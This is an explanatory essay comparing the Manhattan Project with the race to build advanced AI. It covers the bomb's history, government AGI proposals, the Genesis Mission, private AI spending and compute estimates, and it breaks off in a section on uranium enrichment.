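# The Manhattan Project Analogy for AI, and Whether AI Speeds Up Every Other Strategic Technology

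## The Manhattan Project and why AI is compared with it

The Manhattan Project was the United States programme, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Politicians, officials and researchers compare it with the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some treat the project as a plan to copy, in which enough money, machines and talent are put behind one goal to reach it before a rival does. Others treat it as a warning. Both views involve separate claims about how a technology gets built, who can build it, and what it does for the country that has it first.

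### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found what looked like much lighter elements. They sent their results to the physicist Lise Meitner, who had escaped Nazi persecution and was living in Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. It also releases neutrons, and if enough of them split other nuclei, they sustain a chain reaction. By March 1939, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, three teams in Paris and New York had measured enough neutrons per fission for a chain reaction. Physicists discussed keeping such results secret, but those discussions ended when the Paris team published.

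Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, had pressed hardest for secrecy. He feared that German scientists would build a bomb first, and in the summer of 1939 he asked his old friend Albert Einstein for help. Einstein's letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August, warned that "extremely powerful bombs" were now conceivable. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* says Einstein drafted it with Szilard's help; other histories say Szilard and his fellow refugee Eugene Wigner wrote it for Einstein to sign. Roosevelt heard the case in October and, though worried at first about where to find the money, set up a committee on uranium. The committee's first research funding was $6,000.

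The work stayed small for two years, and British calculations did much to change that. In early 1940 Frisch, by then in Birmingham, and another émigré, Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about five kilograms of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. A British government committee code-named MAUD then concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the Department of Energy's *Early Government Support* ranks the committee's report as the most influential of several such studies. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and a month later Roosevelt tentatively approved building a bomb. In June 1942 he approved a budget for full-scale plants. In August the Army Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan District, named after the location of its first headquarters, and General Leslie Groves took charge that autumn.

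The Manhattan Project's main work took place at three sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, ran three industrial processes side by side to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Hanford, in Washington State, ran reactors that turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, an artificial element that can also sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. More than 51,000 people built and operated Hanford, according to the Department of Energy's *The History of a Park Dedicated to the Manhattan Project Story* (2020). At Los Alamos, in New Mexico, a little over 6,000 staff under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer designed and built the weapons. Oak Ridge's uranium went into the bomb called Little Boy and Hanford's plutonium into Fat Man (National Park Service, *Park Overview & Statistics*).

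Little Boy worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. In 1944 the scientists confirmed that Hanford's plutonium would not work that way, so Los Alamos had to turn to implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Some of the people building it privately doubted that it would go off. They tested one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, under the name Trinity. The Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test* puts the energy released at 21,000 tons of TNT, four times what most at Los Alamos had predicted. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped Little Boy, whose design nobody had fully tested, on Hiroshima. Another dropped Fat Man, an implosion bomb, on Nagasaki three days later. By common estimates the two explosions killed about 120,000 people at once, and radiation killed tens of thousands more. Japan offered to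 surrender within days, though historians still argue about how much the bombs influenced that decision.

### Training and running an AI model

Most of the AI that people compare with the atomic bomb consists of language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These programs take in text and produce text, and they now also write software, operate other programs and carry out long tasks. Engineers start with a huge network of simple calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at first. They do not write the model's abilities line by line.

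Training sets the model's weights. A computer gives the model some text and has it predict the next word. The computer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of words. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematical problem or writing code. An automatic check or a human grader scores each attempt, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

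Running a finished model is simpler than training it. The weights stay fixed, and the model reads the user's text and produces an answer one fragment at a time. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of users, or runs thousands of copies of a model to do research, still needs enormous numbers of chips. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the computing work and the chips that do it.

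A model's weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Most American developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, keep their weights private.

Two further terms describe levels of AI ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive task. People who propose a Manhattan Project for AI usually want it to build AGI or superintelligence.

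### "A Manhattan Project for" everything

People called for Manhattan Projects for many other causes before AI. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) listed the causes for which people were then demanding one: cancer, AIDS, solar power, fusion, thorium reactors, global warming, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and the defence of Manhattan against rising seas. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, also charted how often the phrases "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project" appeared in books scanned by Google. Both were rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell.

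Most people who use the phrase "Manhattan Project" mean a big government investment in science, but Wellerstein objects that the real project was much stranger. The whole project was secret. Nobody publicly called for an atomic bomb in 1942, and the project's security staff would have silenced anyone who tried. Roosevelt paid for the early work out of discretionary funds because, as his science administrator Vannevar Bush told him, defending a budget before Congress "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush had guessed that the project would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. At its peak it employed nearly one American in a thousand, most of whom did not know what they were making. Science in the usual sense was a small part of the project. Los Alamos received about 4% of the money, while Hanford and Oak Ridge received around 80%.

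The project's purpose also changed. The scientists began it because they feared a German bomb, and they meant theirs as a deterrent. Germany, it turned out, never committed the resources to build one. By 1945 those in charge mostly assumed that they would use the bomb, and against Japan. Wellerstein adds that haste and secrecy left almost no room to think about what would come after the war, so the United States emerged believing in a single atomic "secret" and a lasting monopoly. But Soviet spies had been inside the project all along. Wellerstein would accept a new Manhattan Project only against a danger on the scale of a Nazi atomic bomb. For most other purposes, he thinks the Human Genome Project, an open collaboration between governments, universities and companies, might be a better model.

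His list omits AI, although the comparison had already been made as a joke. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* reports that John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", remarked in 1978 that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, some further geniuses and the funding of "0.3 Manhattan Projects". Serious calls for an AI Manhattan Project came in the 2010s, and by 2019 Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* described them as "thick on the ground". Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had made one. Ron Brachman, a former manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to give a machine the competence of a three-year-old. Commentators also used the name for DeepMind, the London company that had set out to build AGI.

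Since then the phrase has moved into government. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and nine months later the White House launched an AI-for-science programme, the Genesis Mission. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "ubiquitous" and thinks it has prevailed over about fifty other analogies, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes several "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way, funded by some of the world's richest companies.

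Researchers who study how to govern AI mostly compare it with nuclear weapons for a different reason. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, finds that they often base the comparison on the scale of the possible harm, since nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that might cause a global catastrophe. Many of them want to learn what to avoid, so people who want to prevent a race cite the same history as people who want to start one.

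### The claims inside the comparison

Taken apart, the comparison contains at least five claims.

1. A crash programme can deliver the technology. A crash programme is a large, urgent, centrally directed effort to build one thing in the shortest possible time. In 1942 the United States had no plant that could make bomb material in quantity, and three years later it had two working types of bomb. To ask for a Manhattan Project for AGI is to suppose that money and central direction would buy similar speed. Martin and Halina point out that the name itself brings an implication of success.

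2. Scarce inputs decide who can build it. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states could produce on an industrial scale. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see the counterpart in advanced AI chips, which developers need both to train a model and to run it, and they put the American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds. If the parallel holds, whoever controls the chips has a say in who may enter the race.

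3. A lead can be protected. American planners in 1945 counted on keeping the bomb to themselves for a long time. In AI the things to guard would be the weights of the best models and the methods for training them.

4. The result transforms power. Vladimir Putin has said that the country that leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts the thought in the language of international relations: a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn a world of states with no authority above them into a hierarchy with itself at the top. The usual term for a lead that large, one that lets its holder dominate all rivals, is a decisive strategic advantage.

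5. Being first justifies the risks of haste. Hurrying makes an accident more likely, and delay makes it more likely that a rival wins. If defeat looks worse than an accident and the rival looks close, then hurrying is the lesser evil. The builders of the bomb reasoned in this way. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the Trinity test, which they went ahead with although they saw some risk, if a small one, of setting fire to the atmosphere.

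Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, a crash programme might produce AGI on schedule, but a rival might copy it within months. The first claim would then be true and the third false. The argument for haste depends on the two claims before it, because it is hardly worth risking a serious accident for AGI that confers little power or a lead that is lost at once. It also depends on a guess about how close the rival is.

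### What AI is supposed to do that the bomb could not

Another claim is that AI, unlike the bomb, speeds up research in every other field that matters to national strength. An atomic bomb has one use, and having it did not help American engineers design a better radar or break a cipher. The Manhattan Project did leave useful by-products, including the national laboratories and nuclear medicine, but these came from its reactors, laboratories and trained people, not from the bomb itself.

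With AI, the product itself would do the research. Much of the work in any science consists of reading, forming hypotheses, writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results, and a model that can do these things in one field can often do them in others. Its owner can also run many copies at once. On this view, a country with the best AI would pull ahead in many strategic capabilities, meaning abilities that affect the balance of power between states, such as code-breaking, submarine detection or weapons production. AI could also do AI research, and if each AI improves the next, progress could speed itself up in what theorists call an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the mere possibility of this could set off an arms race.

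The claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one treats AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads across the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Klyman and Piliero list this among the traits that AI does not share with nuclear weapons, and observe that a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The stronger version treats AI as a meta-technology that mainly speeds up the invention of other technologies. AI would take over part of the scientist's own job, whereas electricity lit the laboratory and powered its instruments. Martin and Halina found a form of this expectation in the 2019 calls, which implied that whoever mastered AI first would get a huge head start on the next wave of technology, and therefore in trade and arms.

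## AI as a state crash programme

### Proposals for a government AGI project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he forecast that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government to respond much as it did to Covid in the spring of 2020, when officials dismissed the danger for weeks before Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He thought the trigger might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading labs. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, and the country would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He doubted that the government would simply take over the companies, and thought a joint venture more likely, with the labs and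 cloud companies working under defence contracts as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

Aschenbrenner's main reason for not leaving superintelligence to a startup is the risk of theft. He doubts that any private company could keep the model's weights from Chinese intelligence without government help. He also objects to leaving that much military power with a chief executive, which he likens to giving Elon Musk command of the nuclear arsenal. And he expects competing companies to rush through the most dangerous stage, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use part of that lead for safety work. He predicts that a government project will happen but is much less sure that it would be competent. The period he gave for it has not ended, but as of December 2026 the leading American labs remain separate, competing private companies.

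On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally proposed a government programme to build AGI. The programme came first among the 32 recommendations that MeriTalk counted in the commission's annual report, and The Washington Times (2024) described it as modelled on the Manhattan Project. By the commission's definition, AGI would match or beat people in every cognitive domain and "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most people call superintelligence. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and national priority for the project from the Pentagon, but it gave no specific plan for investing the money. Its reason was the rivalry with China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes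 its judgement that the two countries are "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to the next. That judgement covers many technologies and leaves open whether China was racing for AGI in particular.

Three months later, on a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", a phrase Gibbons quotes. Private companies were running that race, so Wright was describing what he saw happening more than proposing anything new.

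*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how a centralised project could run, without taking a view on whether the government should attempt one. The legal route might be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used the act to take control of the compute needed for frontier training, it would in effect ban that training everywhere else, without owning any labs. It is doubtful that the act extends that far, especially if Congress and the courts do not agree.

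Much of the design is about how to stop, whereas Aschenbrenner's project is meant to win. Technical staff would report to the leadership regularly, whenever compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a preset list. Either the staff or the leadership could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, could refuse a new training run. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that began in 1959 and within a year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A separate team would work out how to verify an international agreement to limit AI, in case the project concluded that it could not build AGI safely and had to give up.

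### The Genesis Mission

The programme that the White House did launch has a different purpose, which is to apply AI to scientific research. *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission*, which President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

Its central component is what the order calls the American Science and Security Platform. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud computing to the federal government's scientific datasets, which the order describes as the largest such collection in the world. The department will use these data to train scientific foundation models, large models of a field such as biology or materials that researchers can adapt to many tasks. AI agents will then search possible designs, test hypotheses and evaluate experimental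 results. AI-directed robotic laboratories will run some of those experiments, and their results can be added to the data.

The order gave the Secretary of Energy a series of deadlines:

- By 23 January 2026 (60 days), list at least 20 national science and technology challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials, fusion, quantum computing and microchips.
- By 22 February (90 days), identify the computing, storage and networks available to the mission.
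- By 24 March (120 days), choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to bring in others.
- By 22 July (240 days), review the robotic laboratories and production plants that could run experiments under AI direction.
- By 21 August (270 days), seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of the challenges.
- Within a year, and every year after that, report to the president on progress, including measurable scientific advances.

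The secretary runs the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission day to day.

Genesis uses AI as a research tool, whereas the commission wanted the state to produce AGI. Genesis teams apply models, many of them from private companies, to research in fusion, geothermal energy or enzyme design. The order mentions speeding up AI development, and the department will train specialised models, but the order doesn't direct anyone to build AGI. Genesis is therefore a bet that AI speeds up other technologies. Its success or failure will provide little evidence about whether a crash programme can deliver AGI.

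#### Money

The order provided no funds. It repeatedly uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations", so the mission depends on Congress and on agencies' existing budgets. By July 2026 those agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

Congress has been less supportive. Wilkinson (2026) reported in late November, in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work in 2027. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. "We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. Groves did not have to appeal publicly for money, because Roosevelt and Bush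 had kept the early Manhattan Project work away from Congress altogether.

Companies have filled part of the gap. In October, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) listed pledges from 11 companies, led by Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. The total has since reached $2.5 billion. It is mostly computing, access to models and similar help in kind, which is hard to compare with cash because a credit costs the giver less than its list price if the chips would otherwise be idle.

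According to some reports, Gil's office has diverted funds from other research to Genesis. Gil disputed this in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The suspicion is understandable, because a programme that grows while the department's budget stays flat has to take money from something else. But the two sides may also be counting differently. If a physicist gets a grant to calculate the behaviour of quarks with the help of AI, officials could count it as money for either particle physics or Genesis. For a laboratory, the useful question is whether grants are now harder to get for work without an AI component.

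#### The first-year projects

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research on 21 of the challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports that this led to 278 awards in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is worth $60 million over three years and aims to get nuclear plants built faster and run more cheaply. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes 12 larger "Phase II" awards made in October, worth $159 million together, or about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its fusion demonstration machine. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand the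 database of RNA structures fivefold to give models more data to learn from. Fermilab will use AI to design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

By the mission's first anniversary, the portfolio had reached 297 projects at 369 institutions, and the list of challenges had grown to 33. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) presents these numbers as major milestones, along with the company pledges and Lux, a new supercomputer that the department brought online in less than a year. The department has also unveiled the platform. All of these add capacity for research, and much of the rest of the fact sheet describes planned work, such as a Brookhaven National Laboratory project that will simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day. After one year, Genesis therefore offers hardly any evidence on whether AI can achieve the mission's stated goal of doubling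 the productivity of American science within a decade. The scientists are not at fault, since most of them won their awards between July and October.

(The department's recent announcements say "Super Intelligence", or SI, where those of July said AI. The new name arrived around the time of a White House order on "super intelligence" in September, and it covers ordinary present-day systems. It has nothing to do with superintelligence in the usual sense.)

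### Who is spending the money

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 money by Martin and Halina's conversion. At its peak in 1944, it employed roughly 130,000 people and took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the same share today at $122 billion a year.

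Private companies are spending far more than that. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts Amazon's share at $220 billion, Google's at $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft's at $170 billion and Meta's at $135 billion to $145 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, notes that the total is nearly three times what the same companies spent two years ago. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, they spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project in less than three weeks.

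Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's figure includes its warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. Some of the building is outside the United States. Even so, the total is about six times a Manhattan-sized budget, and all four companies have signalled that they will spend more in 2027. It is less clear whether they can keep this up. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion left after investment over the past twelve months, against $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. Unlike a wartime government, which can spend at a loss for as long as it can borrow, companies need investors who expect their money back.

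| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | Private AI build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2 billion in total (about $30 billion in 2019 money) | Over $5 billion from agencies, plus $2.5 billion in company tools and computing | $720–740 billion in 2026 from four companies |
| Share of US GDP | About 0.4% in the peak year | Under 0.02%, even if agencies spent their $5 billion in one year | About 2.4% |
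| Peak workforce | About 130,000 | No single workforce; teams at 369 institutions | No single workforce; staff of rival firms and their suppliers |
| Who pays | Federal government | Federal agencies and companies | Companies, their investors and their lenders |
| Who decides | General Groves, answering to a few senior officials | Energy Secretary, with the president's science adviser | Each company's executives and board |
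| Competing teams | One project, which tried rival methods side by side | 297 projects with separate aims | Several, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Defined finish | Yes, a working bomb | No; a goal of doubled scientific productivity in ten years | No; developers have no agreed test for AGI |

The American AI effort therefore has several times the money of a crash programme but lacks the central direction. The government has a programme that uses the Manhattan Project's name, but its funding as a share of the economy is a small fraction of the original project's.

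### How large a training run could a national project fund?

Berg and Ho asked what would happen if the government did take charge. They assumed a project that pools the private sector's chips and spends, relative to GDP, as much as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. They estimated that this would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. An operation is one addition or multiplication, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations. This run would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and 500 times as large as the largest they knew of in July 2025.

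The arithmetic is simple enough to follow step by step.

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of it goes on hardware.
2. Chips improve, so a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. Three years of purchases are then worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at the starting price. The hardware is worth 0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion, or about $779 billion at that price.
3. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, judging by Nvidia's H100 chip. The whole stock can do about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
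4. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.
5. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so the project gets only 40% of that, about 5.9 × 10²⁸.
6. Calculating with shorter, less precise numbers doubles the speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹.

A second estimate, based on Nvidia's projected sales, gives a cluster equivalent to 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho say it could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Applying the first method's assumptions about waiting time and precision lowers this to a little under 2 × 10²⁹, close to their headline number. The cluster would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think a government could find the electricity by using its emergency powers, and that chips would run short first.

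The $244 billion budget in the first step is 0.8% of GDP, the share the United States spent on NASA at the height of Apollo. The Manhattan Project, which the title refers to, took 0.4%. At that share, the result halves to about 6 × 10²⁸.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had estimated that training runs of the same size, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would probably be possible by 2030 without a national project. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project would get there about two years sooner. Around half of that gain would require no new money, because putting the country's compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

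That second point now matters more, because private spending has overtaken the first. The four companies' budgets for 2026 are three times the yearly sum in the calculation. If all $730 billion went into one machine, the same formula, with one year's improvement in chips, would again give about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. But four firms split the spending, and they use much of what they buy to serve customers. A state could now contribute mostly by concentrating the chips in one place, which would require taking them away from paying users.

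Berg and Ho list several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan, which might itself prompt a national project, could cut off the supply of chips. Buying on this scale would push prices up. Some steps also have to happen in order. Engineers make a series of smaller runs before a very large one to find out what breaks, and more money can shorten that process only so much. The calculation also estimates only the size of a training run, and nobody knows what size of run, if any, produces AGI.

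### When can a crash programme finish the job?

If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb in 1935, because nobody yet knew about fission and so nobody could have said what to spend the money on. Levin and Maas (2020) use this example in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* to ask how anyone could tell when AGI is "a Manhattan Project away".

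Levin and Maas's answer depends on a problem's surface area, meaning how many people can usefully work on it at once. A problem that needs one deep idea after another has a small surface area, and hiring thousands of scientists barely helps. Once researchers have broken it into well-defined parts, thousands can work side by side and more money speeds up progress. The bomb had reached that stage by 1942, with the work divided into enriching uranium, making plutonium and shaping the explosives. Levin and Maas call this stage the runway, when a Manhattan-sized effort could finish the job within several years. They acknowledge that AGI may never have a runway. The last obstacle might be a single inexpensive idea that makes existing machines sufficient, in which case the thousands of engineers would have been unnecessary.

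In 2020 they thought AI was probably not there yet, relying heavily on how the companies behaved. No AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. The computing to train GPT-3, the most startling model of that year, had cost an estimated $12 million, less than the missiles and pilot's helmet for one fully loaded F-35 fighter. They reasoned that Silicon Valley would have been investing far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach.

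AI has now reached the point where a crash programme could work. Levin and Maas proposed six signs of this to watch for, and the behaviour of the main actors has changed most. They defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one "effectively beyond the means of the private sector", costing about $80 billion a year. Amazon alone now spends more than twice that. Much of this spending is a bet on selling today's AI, and investors can be wrong, but companies would be unlikely to buy chips at this rate if they thought progress depended on a theoretical breakthrough.

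Another sign is whether researchers can predict the return on resources. In AI they partly can, because developers have for years been able to use the compute and data that go into a larger model to forecast how well it will predict text. Forecasting which new abilities it will have is much harder. A further sign is whether progress depends on things that money can buy in quantity, such as hardware, or on rare human insight. AI progress depends much more on hardware, and as models take over parts of AI research, money can buy some of the insight too.

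Levin and Maas also ask whether several approaches can be pursued in parallel and whether experiments give quick answers. Rival AI labs pursue different approaches, so parallel work is possible. The speed of experiments varies. A computer can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, and training on such tasks can go fast. It takes far longer to learn whether a model can run a laboratory well for a year, and the largest training runs take months.

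AI still lacks the remaining sign, a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if all were solved. In 1942 the physicists did not know how much uranium they could enrich, but they knew what enriched uranium was for. AI developers can say what they will try next, but not which step will be the last. AI in 2026 therefore looks like a field where money clearly buys progress but the remaining distance is unknown. It has more of a runway than Levin and Maas saw in 2020, but less than Groves had.

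A government could misread these signs. DARPA did so in 1983, when it began spending about $100 million a year on a ten-year programme to build what would now be called AGI, with only a primitive idea of what that would involve. Levin and Maas think such mistakes will recur, but that one success after nine premature sprints would still matter enormously.

### Objections to the crash-programme model

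Martin and Halina gave five reasons in 2019 why AI was unlike the Manhattan Project, and their claim about money has held up worst. They wrote that only a wealthy state could spend on the scale of the bomb, probably only in wartime, and that no AI project came near it. Companies have since spent more than that in peacetime. The claim has held up rather well for governments, however. Their example was the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion, and the Genesis Mission has had trouble getting a tenth of that amount.

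They also argued that the hard science came before the Manhattan Project, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence. They are right that nobody does, but the lack of a theory has been less of an obstacle than it seemed, because the developers of language models have made great progress by training larger networks and seeing what they could do. The science of the bomb was also not quite finished in 1942, as the forced switch to implosion in 1944 showed.

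Martin and Halina's objection about the goal is stronger. After the Trinity test, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew it had succeeded, but there is no agreed test that would show the same for AGI. One reply is to choose a narrower, measurable aim, such as a model that can do the work of an AI researcher. They anticipated this reply, and say that narrow aims would mean many separate projects, with no single one to compare with the bomb. That may not follow, since a model that could automate research would be a single aim with very wide effects. Officials would still argue over whether they had reached it.

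The other two reasons are that the Manhattan Project's scientists worked together and shared a motive. The arrival of refugees from Central Europe had given the United States an unusual number of the world's best physicists. During the war, nearly all the relevant ones worked on one project, and fear of a German bomb kept them there. AI researchers work for rival companies and respond to profit. Aschenbrenner would answer that fear of China will eventually cause the labs to merge. Perhaps it will, but two years after the commission's report it has not, and AI engineers can resign more easily than a physicist at Los Alamos could in 1944.

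Martin and Halina accept one uncomfortable likeness between AI and the Manhattan Project. The project's scientists built a working bomb and then had little say in what happened to it. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of them in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war and predicted the arms race that followed, but officials went ahead. Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies built it piece by piece, amid disputes over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

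The grid also suggests a different objection to a government AGI project, one that accepts nearly all of Aschenbrenner's premises. Even if AI will soon do most mental work and armies will depend on it, armies also depend on electricity, steel and computers, and no government ran a Manhattan Project for any of them. Governments buy these from private suppliers and keep secret only the last few steps, in which a contractor turns ordinary materials into a stealth bomber. A rival with plenty of electricity still cannot build the bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state runs so much of their supply chain. If AI is a general input that becomes a weapon only when combined with secret data, tools and plans, the government can buy it from private suppliers and guard the combination.

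The dispute therefore depends on how much a model can do without those additions. In 2024 it was often not much. On one set of real software problems, GPT-4 by itself solved about 2%, while other developers' software built around a model raised the figure to between 14% and 23%. Models have since learned to use tools and carry out long tasks with less help. As models do more of the final steps themselves, a stolen copy becomes more useful and guarding only the end of the chain becomes less effective. A government that wants to keep a capability from others will also look for the stage that is hardest to reproduce, which for frontier AI may be the enormous training run at the beginning.

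The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Aschenbrenner expects defence contracts, and notes that Boeing worked with the military to develop the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project. The B-29 was a crash programme that did not require the government to own Boeing.

The customer model does not settle who gives the orders. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for public ownership because he thinks oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction. That reason would hold even if the Pentagon could buy all the AI it wanted. Gibbons compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because in each case one person makes a decision that could harm millions. A government can limit that power by regulation, by contract or by taking over the company. Only a takeover resembles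 the Manhattan Project, and even in that project very few people made the decision to use the bomb.

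## Fissile material and computing power as limits

Building a new frontier AI model takes chips, memory, electricity and buildings, some of which are in very short supply. Critics of the Manhattan Project comparison often point out that a bomb needs scarce material, whereas anyone can copy an AI model at almost no cost, but this contrast holds only for models that have already been built.

### How material governed the bomb

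Uranium is about as common in the Earth's crust as tin, but only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the plants at Oak Ridge had to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than 1%. One plant used electromagnets, another pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, and a third used heat. A single pass achieved very little separation, so the operators had to repeat the process many times.

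Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into producing fissile material. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, accounted for 63% of the project's spending through 1945, and Hanford, which made plutonium, accounted for 21% (Schwartz et al., *Atomic Audit*, 1998). Copper was so short during the war that the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the electromagnets at Oak Ridge.

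A little algebra shows how much uranium had to go in for each kilogram that came out. Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of natural uranium and turns it into a mass P of enriched product and a mass T of leftovers, which engineers call tails. Let xf, xp and xt be the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the tails. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T. No uranium-235 disappears either, so F × xf = P × xp + T × xt. Replacing T with F − P and rearranging gives the feed per kilogram of product:

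F/P = (xp − xt)/(xf − xt)

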